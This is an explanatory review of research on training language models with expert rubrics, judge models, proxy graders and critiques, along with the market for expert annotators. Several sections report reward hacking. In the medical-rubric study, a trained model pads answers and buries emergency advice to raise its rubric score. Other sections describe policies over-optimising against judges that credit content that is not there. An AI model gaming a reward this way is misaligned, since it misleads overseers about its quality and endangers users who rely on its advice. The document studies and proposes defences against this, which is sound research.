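2. The team turns the explanations into four weighted criteria. A rewrite should keep the user's intent (0.35), keep names and other key details (0.25), be specific (0.25) and be a clean, single-line query (0.15). A judge model scores each criterion from 0 to 2.
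3. The team compares the judge model's scores with held-out expert labels, to check that it ranks good and bad rewrites as the experts did.
4. GRPO trains the rewriter on a blend of the judge model's score and an automatic measure of how well the search worked.

A rewrite that gets full marks except for a 1 on names and details has a rubric score of 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.15, or 0.875.

The team wanted a graded reward because GRPO trains the model only on differences in reward within a group. If a successful search earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, a group in which all the rewrites succeed or all fail provides no training signal. If each rewrite succeeds with probability *p*, this happens in a group of eight with probability *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. For a hard question with *p* = 0.1, that is 43%.

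In practice the problem was much worse. Only 6.5% of groups had any variation in the all-or-nothing reward, compared with about 44% for the full blend. All eight rewrites failed in only 18% of groups, so hard questions were not the main reason. Together, these figures suggest that all eight succeeded in about three quarters of groups.

The experts' rubric contributed little to this increase, since a graded version of the automatic measure already produced variation in 41.4% of groups without it. The rubric had more effect on what the model learned. When trained with the automatic measure alone, the rewriter got an answer into the top three results for 71.9% of questions, the same as searching with the user's own words. Adding the rubric raised this to as much as 74.0%.

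The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 6% on this measure and 6.7% on a related one that gives more credit for a higher position. Both gains are for the full method over a rewriter trained on the all-or-nothing reward, which scored 68.0%, worse than no rewriting. The full method beats no rewriting by about two points. The comparison between the two rewards also slightly favours the graded one, because the team replaced groups without variation only when training with the graded reward.

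The rubric made the rewriter less dependent on how the team measured success. The team trained rewriters on the top ten results and tested them on the top three. The one trained without the rubric scored three points lower than when trained on the top three, while those trained with the rubric lost less than half a point.

The experiments don't test financial expertise, because they used Natural Questions, a public set of general questions, rather than financial documents. Bansal and colleagues describe the four criteria as a general version, which a specialist firm would replace with its own experts' rubric. Someone with no financial training could have suggested them. The paper also doesn't report how well the judge model matched the experts in step three, and its "held-out" labels appear to come from the same 100 examples. The automatic measure needs a known answer to every question, which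 a firm often won't have for its own documents.

### Higher scores and worse answers

A model trained on a weighted sum can score higher while giving worse advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) measured scores and advice quality separately on medical questions. The study used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on rubrics from a public collection, each with around 30 items.

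The researchers tested the model on HealthBench in two ways. "Coverage" is its score on the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. "Appropriateness" is its score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care. Neither set was used in training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

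After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. Told "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text. In an emergency case, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before the instruction to call 911.

To see what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and scored them again. Naming one more checklist item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending an unnecessary and risky test hardly changed the reward, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. A neutral paraphrase changed it by about one point, so these last two effects are too small to matter. An answer could therefore score higher if it dropped the most important advice and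 named another checklist item.

The researchers then changed one thing at a time and retrained the model.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical items count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
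| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

ProRubric, the researchers' own method, uses a language model before training to sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. The language model rewrites each group as a short description, ending with a condition that makes the group fail, such as delaying urgent care. An answer gets a group's points only if it meets everything in the group. Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and rewriting them recovered a little more.

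Shortening the answers or increasing the critical weights hardly helped, which suggests that the addition was the problem. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model restored most of the appropriateness, but only because the model then learned very little.

ProRubric still leaves the model well below where it started. The points for different groups still add up, so adding material raises the score. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning did much better. The researchers trained the model on answers that each had the highest rubric score out of six. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about level with ProRubric, though the model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam. The chosen answers may have been better than anything the small model could write, but choosing among six finished answers also gives a model little chance to exploit the rubric.

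These scores came from a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than from clinicians. Its labels on the consensus criteria match physicians' labels slightly less well than physicians' labels match each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a version of the F1 score). The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but 8 with a model related to the one that supplied the training rewards. An OpenAI model scored every version much lower but ranked them in nearly the same order. Two judge models given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers to those of the model trained on the weighted sum, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide. So the decline is probably real, although 28 points may overstate it.

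The effect varies by field. On a general test of whether answers were focused and suited to the user, the weighted sum lowered scores by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in everyday dialogue, but raised them by 16 in writing. Medical rubrics contain many items that an answer can satisfy just by mentioning something, while science rubrics more often require a derivation, which is harder to fake.

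### Priority and proportion

Adding up points can reverse an expert's judgement. Suppose the right triage decision, such as sending the patient to hospital now, is worth 5 points, and ten minor items, such as a reminder to drink water, are worth 1 point each. An answer that misses the triage decision but includes all ten minor items gets 10 out of 15, while an answer that gets triage right and includes four minor items gets 9. A doctor would prefer the second answer because the first misses an emergency, but training would reward the first more.

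Suppose triage and those four minor items form one group worth 9 points, and the other six minor items form a second group worth 6. The answer that misses triage loses the whole first group and gets 6 out of 15, while the answer with the right triage decision gets 9.

Tripling the weight of triage would also put these two answers in the right order, but higher weights didn't help in the experiment, possibly because of how GRPO works. If all eight sampled answers miss the triage decision, none of them gets the points for it, however many it is worth. The answers then differ only in the minor items, so the model learns to include more of those. If a small model often gets triage wrong but can always mention water, much of its training will teach it to mention water.

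Grouping criteria changes how much the expected reward rises when the model improves on one of them. If the model meets each criterion independently, a small rise in the chance of meeting one raises the expected reward in proportion to the group's weight times the chance of meeting all the others in the group. Suppose the model gets triage right one time in ten and includes each of the four minor items nine times in ten. Under a plain sum, improving on triage raises the expected reward 5 times as much as improving equally on one of those items. In the group, it raises the expected reward 9 times as much, because a minor item such as a reminder to drink water adds no reward when the triage decision is wrong, as it usually is.

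Experts may therefore state every criterion correctly, yet the total score may not reflect their sense of priority and proportion. A physician knows that one decision comes before everything else and that a frightened parent doesn't need 30 pieces of advice. She may not think to write this down, and a list of weights can't express it. Her judgement resembles that of Collins's master baker.

The experiment supports this point only indirectly, because software generated the training rubrics and no clinician chose their weights. However, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one on coverage, a weighted sum of criteria that physicians did write, but far lower on the physicians' consensus criteria. Adding up criteria therefore seems to cause distortion even when experts wrote them.

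Missing criteria are another part of the explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues had observed the same reversal, in which judges with a rubric preferred the trained model and judges without one preferred the original. They attributed this to rubrics that omit important failures. When the ProRubric team added one criterion to every list, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness under the plain sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping achieved. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new criterion closely matches what the appropriateness test measures, but the result also shows that experts can put part of their sense of proportion into words once someone notices that it is missing.

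### Credit for content that isn't there

A sound rubric can also fail because the judge model applies it badly. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge model still marks the criterion as met.

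To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion but leave general statements in place, then had two judge models rescore the answers. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the full answer, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini did so in 69.8%. When only general statements were deleted, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The judges noticed the missing content in some cases, but still gave credit in most. GPT-5.5 may sometimes have left a trace of the required content.

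One such mistake can reverse what the model learns from an answer. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the top reward is 0.2 too high. Because 0.6 is above the average of 0.5, training makes that answer more likely. With the correct reward of 0.4, the answer would fall below the new average of 0.45, and training would make it less likely.

Developers use small judge models because training requires so many verdicts. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses 16 answers per question and 7 to 20 criteria, so checking each criterion separately would take 112 to 320 verdicts per question. Fan and Yoon trained an eight-billion-parameter model on physicians' rubrics from HealthBench with each of two judges. In both cases, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell. Expert-written criteria alone therefore don't prevent this problem.

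MetaRubric has the judge score each criterion three ways, on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, and counts only the lowest score. The system also rewords vague criteria during training and gives more weight to the kinds that the model keeps failing. On the accuracy part of HealthBench's hardest questions, it scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher than ordinary GRPO. The advantage is less clear against other training algorithms. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the questionable division by the standard deviation, scored 13.3 with the smaller Qwen model, slightly above MetaRubric's 13.0. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of this size mean little.

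### Correcting and reusing a rubric

These failures are easier to find and repair in a rubric than in a reward model. The ProRubric team traced its problem to the way the criteria were combined by keeping every criterion and changing only the arithmetic. In a reward model fitted to comparisons, the criteria and their weights are spread across billions of numbers. Developers can also test a reward model with edited answers, but they can't directly edit the criterion at fault. Movva and colleagues had to reverse verdicts and train a new reward model to correct one unwanted preference.

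Rewording a criterion is often enough to fix a rubric. Fan and Yoon point out that the criterion "considers the patient's location" rewards a vague remark about regions, whereas "asks for the patient's location" makes the requirement clear. An expert could make this change in a minute without judging any new answers. If a bad answer showed her that she had left something out, she could also add it.

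It is less certain how far rubrics can be reused. A team can apply a published rubric to any number of answers and to new models, but a rubric written for one patient's question is of little use for another's. General rubrics apply to more questions, but Gunjal and colleagues found that training with them improves models less.

A corrected rubric may not work as well when it is reused to train a model afresh, either. Fan and Yoon retrained the smaller Qwen model from the start with the final rubric from a MetaRubric run. The model scored 9.0 on the hard HealthBench questions, barely above the untrained model's 8.8 and below the 10.6 that ordinary GRPO had reached with the original rubric. They suggest that the revisions helped by addressing the mistakes the model was making at that point in training. If so, a rubric needs revising for as long as the model keeps changing, and somebody has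 to check that the revised criteria still match what the expert intended.

### Criteria drawn from comparisons

Experts who can't write a rubric may still be able to choose between two answers, and a language model can try to infer the criteria from their choices. This would combine the ease of comparisons with a reward that people can read. However, the inferred rubric may also reflect irrelevant features that influenced the choices. If radiologists tend to prefer longer reports, the model may list "is thorough" as a criterion, though an expert can read the rubric and remove it.

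Jia and colleagues warn that criteria derived from preferences can reflect the leanings of particular raters and miss finer trade-offs. In their Open Rubric System, the judge model therefore reads two answers without knowing which one people preferred, lists the important differences, and writes weighted criteria for just that pair. The model follows a general guideline on what to prioritise and which failures are unacceptable.

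The system uses human comparisons to improve the guideline instead. A second model starts from a version written by experts and proposes additions, deletions and changes, and the system keeps those that make the judge agree more often with about 2,000 human choices. The second model receives only the overall rate of agreement, not the choices themselves, so it can't easily copy quirks of individual examples. For specialist fields, experts or developers can look at the cases the judge gets wrong and edit the guideline by hand. Jia and colleagues report that the system beat strong reward models on four standard tests and gave better results when they used it for training.

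The system still combines its criteria by taking a weighted average. For each criterion, the judge model gives a score from −2, if the answer is much worse than its rival, to 2, if it is much better. Suppose an answer is slightly worse on triage, which has a weight of 5, and much better on four minor points with a weight of 1 each. Its weighted scores add up to −5 + 8 = 3, so it wins. The guideline can list failures that are unacceptable whatever else the answer offers, but an expert has to realise that bad triage belongs on that list.

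## The cost of expert time and ways to need less of it

Every method described so far requires experts' time. Investors check labels, lawyers write rubrics, and physicians revise criteria as the model changes. Developers have mostly responded by buying more expert time, but some researchers are looking for ways to use less.

### The market for expert feedback

The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering* describes how data companies such as Scale AI and Turing moved from low-paid clickworkers to specialists. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform, is now one of the largest suppliers of such specialists to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States.

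Nobody seems to have a firm figure for the whole trade. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook thinks it is worth at least $17 billion, according to Gold's February 2026 CNN report, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*. Gold doesn't say whether that means yearly sales. It can hardly mean the companies' combined value, since Scale AI alone was worth about $29 billion when Meta bought 49% of it in 2025, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*.

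Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to a report by The Information summarised in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (2026). About 91% came from companies that build large models, and about two thirds went to the contractors. In November Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed $3 billion in annual revenue, but that figure is one month's gross sales of $250 million multiplied by twelve. Investors valued the company at $20 billion that month (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026).

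Pay depends heavily on the profession. Mercor's *Healthcare & Clinical Experts* lists rates of $50 to $180 an hour for clinicians. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article based partly on Mercor's adverts, reports $110 to $250 for doctors, $60 to $150 for lawyers and an average of $111 across the platform. An ordinary AI trainer in the United States earns about $31 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys by October 2026. These are mostly advertised rates, and Dagens PS warns that many workers earn less than advertised.

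The work resembles setting and marking exams. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a copywriter whose first project was to invent questions that users might ask a chatbot, write an ideal answer to each, and list detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Nobody told her whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

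On large projects, different teams do different parts of the job. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida whose team of 40 writes assignments based on fictional cases. In one, the model has to draft a pupil's developmental history from interviews, school records and a medical report. A separate team reviews the model's answers, so the person who knows why a case is tricky may not grade the answers to it.

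Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, draws on cases from her decades of practice. She told Gold that she steps in when an answer seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe. She also described a gut feeling that comes from sitting with a patient and noticing something beyond the history and lab values. A grader who reads only text cannot use that feeling, even if she is paid more.

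### Why hiring more experts isn't enough

Foody says that developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He has an interest in saying so, but reinforcement learning does use up expert judgements very quickly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) found that training directly on an expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs.

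If an expert needs five minutes to read and score a 1,000-word document, scoring 100,000 documents takes about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. At Mercor's average rate, that would cost about $925,000. A large developer can afford that, since Mercor says it pays out more than $4 million a day.

Money helps less when only a few people can make the judgement. Bridgewater can't hire thousands of outside raters to judge what its senior investors would want to read. Experts also can't score the outputs in advance, because the model writes them during training and GRPO needs their scores before it can make the next update. If each update used 100 documents, a single expert would need a full working day to score them, and 1,000 updates would take 1,000 working days.

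### Training on a proxy and returning to the expert

Ye, a researcher in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Benton, who works at the company, tried to get most of the benefit with far fewer expert judgements. They used a language model about as capable as the policy as a proxy for the expert, and corrected it as training went on. The basic loop has five steps:

1. The proxy grades the policy's outputs, and GRPO trains the policy on those grades.
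2. At intervals, the expert grades a small sample of new outputs.
3. When her rating falls, training stops, because the policy has begun to over-optimise.
4. The expert writes critiques of outputs from the policy as it now is.
5. The developers use the critiques to update the proxy, and training continues.

The critiques have to be fresh because the policy no longer writes the kind of text that the proxy learned to grade. Stopping before over-optimisation also matters, because Ye and Benton found it difficult to reverse.

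They tested the approach on two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, learned to plan the first experiment for a research proposal on AI safety. In both tasks, a stronger language model served as the expert, writing a detailed assessment of each output and then scoring it. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed the stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed the plans.

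To measure success, Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores until further training made its outputs collapse into sameness. This raised the expert's rating by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then calculated how much of that gain each cheaper method achieved, which they call the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (rating with the cheaper method − starting rating) / (rating with direct training − starting rating)

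A method that recovers 80% of the gap on stories therefore raises the rating by about 31 points.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with no corrections | 8% | 39% |
| Better instructions for the policy, no training | 0% | 25% |
| Proxy corrected through its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy corrected by fine-tuning, fewer samples | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
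| Proxy corrected by fine-tuning, more samples | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

### Changing the proxy's prompt or the proxy itself

The easiest way to correct a proxy is to give it better grading instructions. Ye and Benton had the expert model compare its own assessments of ten outputs with the proxy's and write a rubric for the proxy to follow. They generated 10 or 20 prompts this way and combined the ones whose grades agreed best with the expert's.

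On the stories, the first rubric helped a good deal and later revisions added little. On the research plans, rubrics did no better than using the proxy unchanged. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to grade. Most of the expert samples were used to choose between prompts and check for over-optimisation rather than to teach the proxy.

Fine-tuning trains the proxy on thousands of the expert's assessments until it writes similar ones, rather than giving it a few examples to read. In the least demanding version for Qwen, the expert assessed 3,000 outputs at the start and 1,500 more in each round. The most demanding version used 20,000 and 10,000. These proxies were robust enough that Ye and Benton dropped the regular checks and just updated the proxies every few hundred steps.

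Written comments seem to have mattered more than scores. A proxy that learned only to predict the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round, although it had as much data as the most expensive version. A proxy that learned from the comments alone did as well as one that learned from both. An expert who dislikes scoring stories could therefore just say what is wrong with them.

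The score-only proxy produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first. Some of their advantage may therefore come from reasoning before scoring rather than from the expert's comments.

Ye and Benton also tried to use fewer samples by selecting the expert's assessments of the most informative outputs, such as those on which the proxy was uncertain or disagreed with the expert. This worked no better than selecting at random. Bridgewater's practice of sending contested labels to investors may still make sense, because it was meant to correct wrong labels, whereas this test only varied the few examples on which a prompt was based.

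It would save even more if developers could spot a poor proxy before training on it. For a small update, the effect on the expert's rating is roughly

change in expert's rating ≈ *η* × average of (expert's rating × proxy's advantage)

where *η* is the size of the update. Suppose the expert would rate four stories 80, 70, 60 and 50, and the proxy gives the first two an advantage of 1 and the others −1. The average product is 10, so training should raise her rating. If the proxy preferred the two weaker stories, the average would be −10 and her rating would fall.

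In the experiments, proxies that agreed more closely with the expert usually produced better policies. But in later rounds her rating sometimes fell even though the agreement was still positive. A clean measurement took around 1,000 expert grades, which would be about 80 hours' work at five minutes each.

### Claude in place of a human expert

Both experiments measure how well a smaller model can learn a larger model's judgement. Ye and Benton acknowledge that this simplifies actual expert preferences, and the difference could be large for tacit knowledge.

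Opus wrote its reasons before giving a score, so its critique probably contains much of what determined the score. A proxy that learns to write similar critiques should therefore learn to score similarly. A human expert, however, may know within seconds that a plan is bad and work out the reasons afterwards, if she can. Her critique may then leave out what she responded to, as the surgeons' explanations left out steps, so the finding that comments work better than scores may not apply to human experts.

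The savings are also measured in outputs rather than expert time, and a human needs longer to write a critique than to give a score. Suppose a score takes five minutes and a critique takes fifteen. An expert would then spend about 8,300 hours giving 100,000 scores for direct training and 2,500 hours writing a tenth as many critiques, which saves about 70% of her time rather than 90%. Qwen's full recovery took a third as many samples, which would save her no time under these assumptions.

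Haiku's results may also overstate how well the method works, because Anthropic made both Haiku and Opus, and the two may have judged research plans similarly from the start. Haiku's uncorrected proxy recovered much more of the gap than Qwen's, which fits this explanation, but the difference could also be due to Haiku being a stronger model. Each method had only one or two training runs, on two tasks. A trial with human experts would be more useful than further runs with models in their place.

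### Training directly on critiques

Ye and Benton's method uses the critiques to train the proxy, and the policy still receives only a number. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques to train the policy itself.

Suppose a model drafts a legal memo, a lawyer comments that it cites the wrong provision, and the model writes a better second draft. That improvement is of little use to future users, who won't have a lawyer at hand to comment on the first draft. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over both drafts mainly taught a model to revise well when given a comment, and hardly improved its first drafts.

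One of their remedies is self-distillation. The model writes the second draft with the comment in view, and training then makes that draft more probable as an answer to the original question, with no comment. Each revision gets an advantage:

advantage = reward of the revision − average reward of the first drafts

If one of four first drafts succeeds and all four revisions do, each revision gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. If the researchers had compared the revisions only with one another, as GRPO normally does, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them.

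Song and colleagues' other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the comment. The model can then learn even from a failed draft with a reward of zero, because the comment describes what went wrong. It can also write its own critique later and use it to revise. They report that both methods beat strong alternatives on logic puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Puzzles and mathematics have answers that a computer can check, so they aren't much like a profession in which experts struggle to explain what they know.

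Comments can also teach the model mistakes. If the lawyer wrongly tells the model that a filing is due in June, self-distillation with an independent check on the date would give the revision a low reward, and training would make that revision less likely. In most professional work, however, the reward comes from the same lawyer or from a proxy that learned from her. The June deadline then earns a high score, and the model learns to write it without being told. In feedback modelling, even an independent check doesn't help, because the model learns to predict the comment whether or not it is right.

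*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), identifies the quality of feedback as the main bottleneck when models criticise and revise their own work. Models do worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and self-criticism can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. When a system stores comments for later use, one bad comment can affect many tasks. A mistake in a written comment is easier to catch than a mistaken verdict, because a second lawyer can read the comment and see that the month is wrong.

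### Why experts might hold back

All of this assumes that experts want to pass on what they know. In *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?*, the Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor compares today's employers with Frederick Winslow Taylor, who sent managers with stopwatches into American factories in the early 20th century to record workers' rules of thumb. Managers could then dictate what each worker did, how and for how long. Workers hated this, and some went on strike. Experts today may fear losing control over their work as well as losing their jobs.

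Some professionals have more bargaining power than others when they refuse to help train AI. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a laid-off car journalist, spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticising AI-written news articles. He argues in *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, that AI would continue without him. He is surely right, since thousands of journalists could take his place. It might matter if every journalist refused, but none of them gains by refusing alone.

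Employees with firm-specific knowledge are harder to replace. O'Connor expects them to have more leverage than they realise, because managers can't extract tacit knowledge by timing their work. Managers also can't easily tell when someone is refusing to share it. Collins lists secrecy among the ordinary reasons knowledge stays unspoken, and an expert who says "I just know" may be hiding a rule she could state. She could grade outputs without ever mentioning the rule, although her verdicts might still reveal part of it.

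Experts can also have good reasons to take part. Chiao expects patients to consult AI whatever doctors do, so she wants to make the answers accurate and safe. She also hopes AI will take over forms and notes, leaving doctors more time with patients. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who trains models during slow months, finds the work rewarding and looks forward to having AI screen new clients. The work has also taught her how limited the models are. Valdes-Dapena says the work has improved his own writing. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours a week on Mercor as from 40 hours helping families.

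O'Connor thinks companies will need workers' trust and a convincing promise that workers will share in the gains. An hourly fee provides neither, because it ends once the model has learned the job. Continuing payments or guaranteed employment would address the fear of replacement more directly. So would letting experts help design a tool they will use themselves, since they would benefit from correcting it.

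Contractors in this trade have plenty of reasons for mistrust. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor suffered a data breach, that contractors filed five lawsuits over it, and that others accused the company of firing them and then offering similar work at a much lower rate. The academic Laura Kittel told the Wall Street Journal that her contract seemed to grant rights to her past and future papers, and that Mercor's AI assistant refused to amend it. Mercor says the clause covers only material that a worker chooses to use on a project.

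Incentives can also distort the grades of experts who cooperate. In 健闻咨询's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026), a doctor who scored a Chinese company's health assistant describes an unwritten rule against giving full marks too easily. The team leader sent work back if it had too many full marks, so the graders looked for faults in good answers. The doctor compares the graders to teachers, who would seem unnecessary if all their pupils scored 100. If developers used such scores as rewards, the model would learn least about the difference between good and excellent answers, even though that is the main thing an expert can teach it.

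### Graders who use AI

A contractor can also let another model do the grading. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026, 404 Media) reports that several contractors on OpenAI projects were fired for this. In International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, one worker said that colleagues use AI all the time, and that "tons" have been caught among the thousands on a project. Mercor says it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches.

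These accounts come from a handful of anonymous workers, so they don't show how common the practice is, but the temptation is easy to understand. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a client that sharply cut the time allowed for each task, while contractors got no pay for tasks that ran over. A model can write a critique in seconds. Methods that depend on critiques therefore save expert time in theory but require the kind of feedback that contractors have most reason to fake.

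Contractors who use AI to do their work are difficult to catch. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software. Guidelines for reviewers on OpenAI projects forbid AI-detection tools as unreliable, so reviewers look for repetitive phrasing, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. These signs can reveal AI use in a written critique, but there is no phrasing to inspect when a contractor only chooses between two responses.

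Neither report shows that the practice has damaged a model. International Business Times Australia mentions research on model collapse, in which a model trained indiscriminately on machine-written text loses information from the original data. That is a concern for the ideal answers that contractors write, but we can infer little from it about verdicts.

The likely harm from AI verdicts depends on the task. GPT-4.1 applied PRBench's criteria about as reliably as a second expert, so a contractor who used it there might do little damage. GPT-4o did worse than guessing when it judged the quality of prose, because it favoured text written by AI. A contractor who submitted its choices as her own would teach the model the habits that developers hire writers to remove.

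Choices copied from a model can do more harm than random or even deliberately wrong ones. Another contractor told 404 Media that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Suppose 55% of honest experts prefer report A to report B, and one grader in five doesn't do the job properly. If those graders choose at random, A still wins 54% of the votes, and if they reverse their honest choices, it wins 53%. But if they all consult a model that prefers B, A's share falls to 44% and the reward model learns to prefer B. The copied choices also agree with one another, so a developer who checks for consistency may think these graders are the most reliable.

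## Experts who differ in skill or opinion

Honest, careful experts still disagree. Suppose ten psychiatrists compare two replies to a patient, and six prefer reply A. The other four may have overlooked a problem with reply B, or they may understand the case equally well but belong to a school that treats such patients differently. The votes are the same either way, but a developer should discount the four votes for B if they are mistakes, and has no good reason to if they are the considered view of a competent minority.

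How to weigh experts who differ depends partly on why the developer consulted them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles: annotators can extend the developers' own judgement, supply evidence about the right answer, or have the authority to decide what the answer should be. More accurate experts should count for more if their verdicts are evidence, but accuracy can't settle a disagreement between two schools of psychiatry that have equal authority over how to treat a patient.

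### The expertise problem

The usual training methods ignore differences in skill and opinion and treat all verdicts as if one person had given them. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) note in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that three well-known projects did this, including one by OpenAI in 2022, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) first described the problem for this kind of training in *The Expertise Problem*. The reliability of a judgment depends on who gives it and what it is about. A cardiologist is a better judge than a dermatologist of a paragraph on heart drugs, but a worse judge of one on rashes.

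Their model adds one number to the Bradley-Terry formula, which measures how closely an expert's choices follow the true rewards. Researchers call it the rationality parameter and usually write it as β. It has nothing to do with the β of the drift penalty, so the formula below uses *c* instead:

*P*(expert chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*c* × (*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

An expert with *c* = 0 chooses at random. If A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's, an expert with *c* = 1 chooses A 80% of the time, and one with *c* = 2 chooses it 94% of the time. In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's version, *c* also varies with the pair being compared. The cardiologist's *c* is high for two paragraphs on heart drugs and close to zero for two on rashes.

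One experiment used four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different region of the task, to train controllers to balance a pole on a cart and to make a simulated figure walk. When software picked teachers at random, the controllers scored 396 on balancing and 259 on walking. When it always picked the most reliable teacher for the pair of behaviors being compared, they scored 756 and 890. The improvement in walking is clear, but the balancing scores varied widely over the five runs.

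Some pairs fell outside every teacher's field, for example when the two clips belonged to different specialists' regions. Pairing similar clips avoids this. It raised the walking score further, to 950, but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because similar clips provide less information. A mixture of similar clips and clips that the reward model was unsure about did well on both tasks.

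In all these tests, the software had exact information about what each teacher was good at. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this isn't feasible with real people, whose expertise nobody can observe directly.

### Choosing whom to ask

Freedman and colleagues added a price for each teacher's answer. At every step, their system can either act on its current estimates or pay a teacher for a comparison, and it plans ahead to estimate which is worth more. In one test, a program recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were relevant. One professor answered at random, one was barely better, and the third was almost always right. The program earned more than rivals that collected all their feedback at the start, and it did much better when it could choose the professor than when one was assigned at random.

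The same method also worked in a simulated vaccine trial where the "teachers" were tests for COVID-19: a $1.20 symptom survey, a $42 antigen test and a $62 laboratory test. It identified the best vaccine with few expensive tests. A rival method that never tested anyone earned slightly more on average because it paid no testing fees, but it never learned which vaccine worked. These problems are very small, with only three kinds of paper or symptom. Freedman and colleagues say that learning a language model's reward would require an approximate version of the method, which they haven't built.

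Barnett, Freedman and colleagues found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) that a less reliable expert can be more informative. If report A is slightly better than report B, a perfectly consistent expert chooses A every time, so her choices don't show how large the gap is. An expert who sometimes mistakenly chooses B shows that the gap is small, but only if the developer already knows how often she makes mistakes.

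Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate an expert's consistency, *c*, from her choices. If experts judge the same pair repeatedly, or several pairs with equal gaps in value between the options, each expert's *c* is proportional to the logarithm of the odds that she picks the better one. An expert who is right 90% of the time has log odds of ln 9, or 2.20, and one who is right 65% of the time has log odds of 0.62, so the first is about three and a half times as consistent.

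### Why a specialist can outvote three generalists

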